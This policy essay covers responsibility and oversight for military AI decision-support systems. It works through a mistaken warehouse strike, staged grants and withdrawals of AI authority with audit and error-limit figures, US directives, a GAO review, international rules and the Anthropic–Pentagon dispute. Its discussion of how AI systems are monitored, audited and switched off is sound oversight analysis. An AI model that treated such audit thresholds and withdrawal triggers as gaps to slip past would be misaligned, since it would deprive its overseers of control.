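Suppose software identifies a warehouse as a missile store with 92 percent confidence and recommends a strike. But the warehouse has held food aid for two years, and the refrigerated lorries that deliver it look like missile transporters from above. Five people or organizations contributed to the error.

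| | What they knew | What they could change | What they have to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | The entry for the site was four years old | Recheck old entries or mark them as unverified | The source and date of each entry, and any corrections |
| Developer | The model often confused refrigerated lorries with missile transporters | Retrain the model or warn against using it on such sites | Test results by type of site, known weaknesses and model version |
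| Integrator | The screen left out the age of the entry and the model's second guess, a food store | Display both | What users can and cannot see, and who approved the design |
| Analyst | Lorries arrived every morning, which is odd for a missile store | Ask for another source or refuse the target | What she checked, how long it took and any doubts |
| Commander | The test report described the weakness, and analysts had 90 seconds per target | Allow more time, exclude such sites or hold fire | Why he relied on the system and approved the strike |

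Any of the five might have prevented the strike, so each can blame the other four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems spread tasks across more people and machines. But one person's blame does not reduce another's. The commander ignored a written warning, and that is no less serious because the data owner was careless.

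The duty to correct the cause should fall on whoever can fix the most. The analyst would have saved one warehouse by refusing the target, but the integrator could help protect every similar site by adding two items to the screen. Müller and colleagues point out that few people notice integrators, who fit AI systems into existing organizations, as long as they do their job well. When something goes wrong, people therefore tend to blame either "design faults" or "user error". In this example, neither explanation would account for the decision to leave the warning signs off the screen.

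The buyer is also responsible, because its contract determines who has to do what. A contract could assign every entry in the last two columns of the table to a particular office. Otherwise, a task may be left to neither the buyer nor its supplier, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike.

Legal liability may follow a different pattern from blame. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision largely protects military suppliers from claims over a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. The developer in this example would therefore have good reason to report the problem with lorries, but less reason to fix it.

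### A named person and a usable record

If responsibility requires knowledge and a real choice, as Matthias argues, an armed force that delegates a decision has to name someone who has both. That person must know the system's error rates and weaknesses for the task, have time to use that knowledge, and be able to refuse without needing permission or risking punishment. If the force names someone who lacks these, it has only decided in advance who will take the blame. Military Times reported that the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said at a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

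When software decides thousands of cases without human review, nobody can answer for each one. The person named as responsible should then be whoever authorized the delegation. She answers for the decision to rely on the system, so she needs regular audits of its errors and the power to suspend it.

The records must let someone who was not there reconstruct the decision. They should include the input data and their dates, the model version and settings, the full output, what the reviewer saw and for how long, and the reasons for approval or refusal. Running the software again later cannot replace these records, because a model can answer the same question differently and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version.

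The records also need to include what the software left out. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which a system filters out the alternatives and presents a single best target, so the commander can only approve or reject it. In the warehouse example, someone who reviewed only what appeared on the screen would see little reason for the analyst to have had doubts. A log of the model's full output would also include the possibility that the building was a food store.

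Even with a complete log, people may not be able to tell why a model produced its answer. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that some AI systems may be difficult to audit afterwards. But people can still explain why they relied on the system by pointing to the tests it passed, the conditions it was approved for and the checks they made. If nobody could explain this before the system was used, it was too early to delegate the decision.

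Secrecy adds a further obstacle. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja 2025) discusses Deeks's argument that national security AI puts one black box inside another, because secret institutions use software whose workings are obscure. Someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee, therefore needs access to the records. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties should state whether AI contributed. The law does not specifically require this, and without good records the Pentagon often could not determine whether AI had contributed.

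Detailed records can also lead officers to protect themselves. If they expect investigators to use every note against them, they may write as little as possible or reject correct recommendations. Military aviation reduces this problem by keeping some safety investigations separate from disciplinary ones, and armed forces could do the same for incidents involving software.

### Decisions that people should not delegate

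Some people argue that certain decisions should stay with humans however reliable the software becomes, partly for reasons of dignity. In *Robots and Respect*, a later paper, Sparrow finds that the criticisms he reviews do not rule out every use of autonomous weapons, then turns to the respect that combatants owe even their enemies. On this view, a person killed without anyone considering whether to take their life suffers an additional wrong, even if the target was lawful. A published response, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that autonomous weapons are no different in this way from weapons that armies already accept. An artillery crew firing at a distant position, for example, does not consider each person there.

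The argument from legal judgement is harder to answer. A proportionality assessment compares expected civilian deaths with expected military advantage, which have no common unit. Software can estimate how many civilians are in a building, but no test can establish how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. A system can therefore be "reliable" only in the sense that it reproduces the judgements of whoever trained it. A policy note by Dorsey for HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, warns that decision support could reduce these assessments to mere calculation. According to the Asser Institute (2023), Woodcock reaches the more limited conclusion that systems currently lack the capacity for such judgements. Better software could overcome her objection, but there would still be no correct answer to test its assessments against.

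Democratic authority is the best reason not to delegate a decision to go to war. Citizens can question a leader who starts a war and vote that leader out, which is part of what makes the decision legitimate. Even if software could predict election results with 99.9 percent accuracy, a country would still have to hold the election, because voting exists to give people the choice.

The best reply to this is that armed forces have a duty to use whatever harms the fewest people. Suppose a human staff makes 20 mistaken strikes in 1,000 and software makes five. Keeping the decision with people then means 15 more mistaken strikes, and the victims' families would take little comfort from knowing that a person had thought about each one. A civilian who did not know which building would be hit would choose the software. This view has some legal support, since the Yugoslavia tribunal also said that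 commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly.

Lower error rates would not end this disagreement, because the two sides differ over whether how a decision is made matters apart from its results. One way to measure how much it matters to someone is to ask how many additional deaths they would accept to keep a person in charge. Someone who answers "none" is using human judgement only as a tie-breaker, while someone who would accept any number has to explain why dignity matters more than the lives of the people it is supposed to protect. Most people would probably answer somewhere in between.

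The conflict arises only where human involvement leads to more deaths. If a reviewer doesn't make the results worse, an armed force can have both human judgement and the lower error rate. But reviewers sometimes do make results worse, and testers can measure this when the question is whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. If the software alone is clearly safer, there is a strong case for letting it answer that question, as long as a named person is accountable for relying on it. There can be no comparable evidence that delegating the decision to start a war would save lives, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the decision had been different.

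## Rules for granting, limiting and withdrawing authority

An armed force can give an AI system very little authority at first, add more as evidence accumulates, and take authority back when the evidence no longer applies. It has to write down in advance what would end the delegation, because officers find it hard to switch off software they have come to depend on.

### Four stages of authority

The procedure below combines existing proposals. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 ten-level scale of automation includes a level at which the computer acts unless a person objects within a set time. CSET recommends recertifying units that use decision-support software, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* calls for setting minimum acceptable results before testing begins.

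| Stage | What the system may do | Evidence for entry | What ends the stage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Produce outputs that nobody uses | A written task, lawful access to the data and a security check | A security fault, or results too poor to be worth improving | Head of the unit that would use it |
| Advice with independent checking | Show its output to staff who have already recorded their own choice | Less harmful errors overall than the current process on the same live cases | An error rate above the limit, changed data or a model update | Head of analysis, after a report from testers outside the programme |
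| Action subject to veto | Act unless a person objects in time | Good results in use, and reviewers who catch planted errors in the time they will have | The same events, or reviewers who no longer catch enough errors | A named senior official who answers for the results |
| Action inside an operating envelope | Act without review of each case | Proof that case-by-case review no longer improves results, and audits that would detect a decline quickly | The same events, a case outside the envelope or a lapse in the audits | The same official, for a fixed period |

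Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports a day about one region. About 100 are urgent, and analysts have time to read 500, which they choose by source and keyword. During shadow running, software ranks the same reports, and a separate team reads a random 500 a day without seeing either selection. After 40 days the team has found 200 urgent reports. The analysts had picked 120 of them, and the software would have picked 170.

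The software did much worse on one dialect than it did overall. Twenty of the 200 urgent reports were in that dialect, and the software would have picked eight of them, while the analysts picked 12. In the other languages, it would have picked 162 of 180, or 90 percent, compared with the analysts' 60 percent. Twenty reports are too few to prove that the software is worse at the dialect, but it must be shown to be better before it can enter the next stage, and nobody has shown that. The head of analysis therefore lets it advise on the other languages and keeps it in shadow running for the dialect.

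At the advice stage, analysts choose their own 500 reports each morning before they see the software's list. They can then swap some of their choices for the software's. The checking team samples the reports that analysts swapped out, as well as those that neither the analysts nor the software chose. This can reveal problems that shadow running cannot, such as analysts giving up good choices because the software ranked them low.

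When the agency moves to action subject to veto, the software fills 450 of the 500 places in the queue, and analysts fill the rest with dialect reports. The roughly 9,000 reports that the software rejects each day wait four hours before they go to the archive. A supervisor reviewing each one would have 1.6 seconds per report, so a veto over single reports would be worthless. The screen could instead group the rejected reports and show how today's groups differ from last week's. A supervisor who saw that the software had rejected all 340 reports from one port could pull them all back at once.

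The software archives reports immediately within an operating envelope, which specifies the languages and sources covered, the model version, and a maximum volume of perhaps 15,000 reports a day. Reports in dialect still go straight to analysts. Many systems should stay at an earlier stage permanently.

### Withdrawing authority

A limit on the error rate is useful only if the agency can tell when the system has exceeded it. On the figures above, the software misses about nine urgent reports a day in the languages it covers, which is about one in every 1,000 reports it rejects. An audit of 300 rejected reports a day would find about nine urgent ones in 30 days. If the software started missing twice as many, the audit would find about 18 in the same period.

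If the agency withdraws authority whenever the audit finds 15 or more missed urgent reports in 30 days, it would do so needlessly in about 4 percent of months when the miss rate had not changed, and it would detect a doubling of the rate only 79 percent of the time. Auditing 600 reports a day, with a limit of 27, would detect a doubling 95 percent of the time and cause fewer needless withdrawals. But a month is a long time to wait, because a doubling would hide another 270 urgent reports over that period.

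Planted reports give a faster warning because nobody has to search for them. If staff plant 20 a day, the software should miss about 14 in a week, or 28 if its misses have doubled. With a limit of 21, the agency would catch the doubling within a week 95 percent of the time, but it would also withdraw authority needlessly about twice a year. The agency still needs the random audit because planted reports only test for problems that staff have thought of.

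Withdrawing an AI system's authority needlessly does little harm in triage, where it means a few days of slower work. In air defence it could leave a base open to attack, so the limit that triggers withdrawal should be looser there, or the crew should be better prepared to take over.

A change in the incoming data can justify withdrawing authority before anyone has measured an error. A source that supplied 1 percent of reports during testing might now supply 10 percent, or the volume might exceed the maximum in the envelope. Software can check for either change every hour, even if nobody has determined which reports are urgent. But these alarms are likely to go off on the first day of a war, when the agency most needs help. If 100,000 reports arrive and the AI loses all authority, analysts will have to choose 500 by keyword.

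Returning the software to the advice stage is better than switching it off. Analysts keep its ranking, and a reserve team checks a sample of what it rejects. A senior official might still reasonably leave the software in charge during the surge, but under a written exception that gives the reason and expires after perhaps 72 hours.

When a model is updated, the new version should go back to shadow running while the old one stays in use. The agency can run both versions on the 20,000 reports its team has already read, which takes hours instead of weeks, but those reports become less representative as events change. If each version needs 40 days of shadow running, the agency cannot meet the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models and may have to skip some releases.

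Moving down a stage should be easier than moving up. Anyone on shift should be able to reduce the software's authority immediately, as operators in the 18th Airborne Corps did when they disabled failing algorithms. Only the official who granted the authority should be able to restore it, and only after new tests. The agency must also keep enough analysts who can choose reports by hand, because without them it can't withdraw the software's authority in practice.

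### How far Directive 3000.09 reaches

The main US rule on giving machines authority over force is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and their design must leave the people in charge with "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and US officials have said that the meaning depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The directive does not require a person to approve every engagement.

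Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further input once someone activates it. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, such as a system that strikes targets unless the operator vetoes them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software can find possible targets, point them out to the operator and help prioritize them.

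Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive applies to weapon systems, so the triage software above falls outside it. Maven is harder to classify because it can send a fire order to a gun. But even if Maven and the gun together count as a weapon system, the operator's choice of target would make it semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. The exemption does not depend on how long the operator looked at the target or what else he could check. A system can therefore gain effective authority over targeting without the review that the Pentagon created for machines with formal authority.

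Several of the directive's requirements for weapons would also suit decision-support software. These include realistic testing, new tests after significant changes, and clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off. Congress has added reporting duties, including annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but these also cover weapons and not other software.

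### The responsible-AI memo and the "AI-first" strategy

A memorandum that Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed in May 2021 covers military AI more broadly, including decision support. It sets out six tenets for responsible AI, on governance, users' trust, the product life cycle, validating requirements, cooperation inside and outside the department, and the workforce. It also reaffirms the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, one of which, "governable", requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

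This principle comes close to a rule on withdrawal, but it sets no error limit and does not assign the decision to anyone. Its legal weight is also doubtful. Alissa Czyz directed a review of the policy for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog. She called the policy a memo and "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

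In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force. Its section on responsible AI requires officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause prevents suppliers from forbidding uses that the law allows. It doesn't establish that those uses are safe, because an officer can lawfully use software in conditions where nobody has tested it.

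The strategy did not repeal the 2021 memo, so officials have two sets of instructions. An official short of time will probably attend to the set that requires monthly reports.

### What the GAO found in October 2026

In a review published on 14 October, the GAO examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and surveyed an official from each. KJZZ reports that the projects included tools to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions.

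Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. This may be a good sign, because looking for risks is part of testing, and the other four may not have looked as hard. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the responsible-AI tenets. Some projects were at an early stage, so there may be time to change the requirements. But if nobody asks the supplier to log what a system rejects, adding that feature later could be expensive.

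Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after fielding. This is the most serious answer, because without monitoring no one would learn that the error rate had passed a limit or that the data had changed. But the GAO did not choose the projects at random, so its figures can't be applied to all 300. Even if it had, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

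The Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help, was also short of staff. By February it had filled three of its ten authorized posts, leaving about 100 projects for each person. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. The working council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said they had problems during that gap that closer cooperation could have eased.

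The GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on staffing. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. It had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. Officials also told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganized, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the Pentagon will follow through.

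Hegseth regards slow staffing and committee work as part of the problem, and in a January speech he called cycles of months and years "unacceptable". He has a point about a council that took most of a year to resume its meetings. But the GAO argues that responsible practices speed up adoption, and Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as "operationally effective AI". In the triage example, the 40 days of shadow running delayed the software but also showed that it should not yet handle the dialect. An agency that skipped the shadow running might have discovered this only after missing a warning.

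### Allied and international rules

Britain has gone further in assigning responsibility. In November 2024 its defence ministry published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that covers AI from planning to use and is not limited to weapons. Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee the work in the main defence organizations, and their published report is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). They belong to the ministry whose systems they oversee, so they are not independent, but Parliament can at least ask a particular officer why a project went ahead.

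The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the closest international counterpart. The United States launched it, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers decision support as well as weapons. It calls on states to define each system's uses, test the system for those uses throughout its life, and train people to avoid automation bias. It also calls on them to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

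These are most of the parts of a staged procedure. However, the declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors, and neither China nor Russia had endorsed it by late 2024. A state can endorse it without disclosing which of its systems have passed a test.

States are discussing a possible treaty on lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by that year. The group works by consensus, so one state can block a text that nearly all the others support.

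The talks concern weapons that identify or select targets and attack them without a person intervening. An agreement limited to such weapons would not cover software that recommends a target for an officer to approve. It could even encourage armed forces to keep a nominal approval step so that their systems fall outside the agreement. Negotiators could reduce this problem by specifying how much time and information a person must have for an approval to count, but compliance would be very difficult to verify because most of the evidence would be in secret records.

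### Nuclear commitments

States have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of decisions to use them, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for such control.

These commitments vary in how much of the decision they cover. A state that promises human control of only the final order could still automate the assessment of warnings, which was Stanislav Petrov's job in 1983. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review covers more, because it keeps a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions. But it does not settle how much the human has to know, since an officer who only reads out a system's warning is still in the loop.

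### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The "any lawful use" clause led to a dispute over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its software. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the company's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

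Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that some uses were beyond what current technology could "safely and reliably do". The company also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Pete Hegseth, who leads the Pentagon, called these concerns understandable, according to the company's undisputed account of a meeting in February. But he said that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

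When Anthropic refused, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. Trump wrote that the country would never allow a company to dictate how its military fights.

The two restrictions raise different questions. The one on autonomous warfare concerns the conditions under which Claude is reliable enough to use. The developer may know more than the Pentagon about how its model fails, but the Pentagon knows more about the operation and can run its own tests. The developer could therefore state the conditions it has tested, and the Pentagon could go beyond them only if a named official accepted the risk in writing. The Pentagon would then make the final decision, but a developer that thought the use too dangerous might still not want to take part.

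People disagree about whether the law should permit AI surveillance and whether a company may refuse to help with it in the meantime. Better testing would not settle either question, even if it showed that a system could track people with perfect accuracy.

The strongest argument for the Pentagon's position is that commanders can't plan operations around software whose maker reserves the right to restrict it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty". On this view, elected governments should decide what their armed forces do, since voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. The counterargument is that no company has to sell a product for every purpose. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens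 Federal AI Procurement* describes a filing in which 17 former officials warned that penalizing a supplier for its safeguards would discourage other suppliers from having any.

Neither side disputes that the Pentagon can buy from another supplier, and Amodei offered to help it switch. The lawsuits are about the penalties, and two courts applying different laws have reached different results. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that one of the two supply-chain designations was illegal. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that this ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products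 in their work for the department. The ruling does not exclude the company from the whole federal government.

The courts also emphasized different facts about Anthropic's control over its model. The California court found that the company had no technical means to enforce its usage terms, had no access to Claude once it was in a national security system, and could not see how the department used it. The appeals court noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and accepted that the department could reasonably fear the company would use such training to block work that the contract allowed. Both courts' points can be true, because a supplier with no access to a deployed model can still change the next version. An armed force faces this risk with any supplier, which is another reason to test each update before relying on it.

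On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

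The dispute also shows how hard it can be to withdraw a system quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the department demanded up to six more months of service from the company it had just called a security risk. The designation was immediate, but Claude was already part of other companies' products and the department's daily work. An agency that wants to be able to withdraw a model within a day has to arrange a replacement, or keep enough staff to work without one, before it grants the model any authority.

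### Pending US legislation

Congress could turn some of these policies into law through the annual defence authorization bill, but the 2027 bill had no final text by the start of December. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That version includes the 30-day deadline for handing over the Minab report.

The House and Senate still have to agree on a common text. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (The Legal 500, 2026) identifies the total level of defence spending as the main obstacle, followed by how to respond to possible new military action against Iran. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that on 1 December lawmakers were also trying to add limits on chip exports. If they don't finish before the new Congress meets in January, the bill lapses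 and Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers in November, will control what replaces it. They have promised much closer oversight of the Pentagon.

The GAO has asked Congress to consider the smaller step of ordering the Pentagon to carry out two earlier recommendations. The Pentagon would have to specify which offices are responsible for collaboration on AI and put someone in charge of identifying its AI workforce, with a timetable. Neither recommendation would set an error limit for any system, but an agency can't enforce such a limit without people assigned to check.
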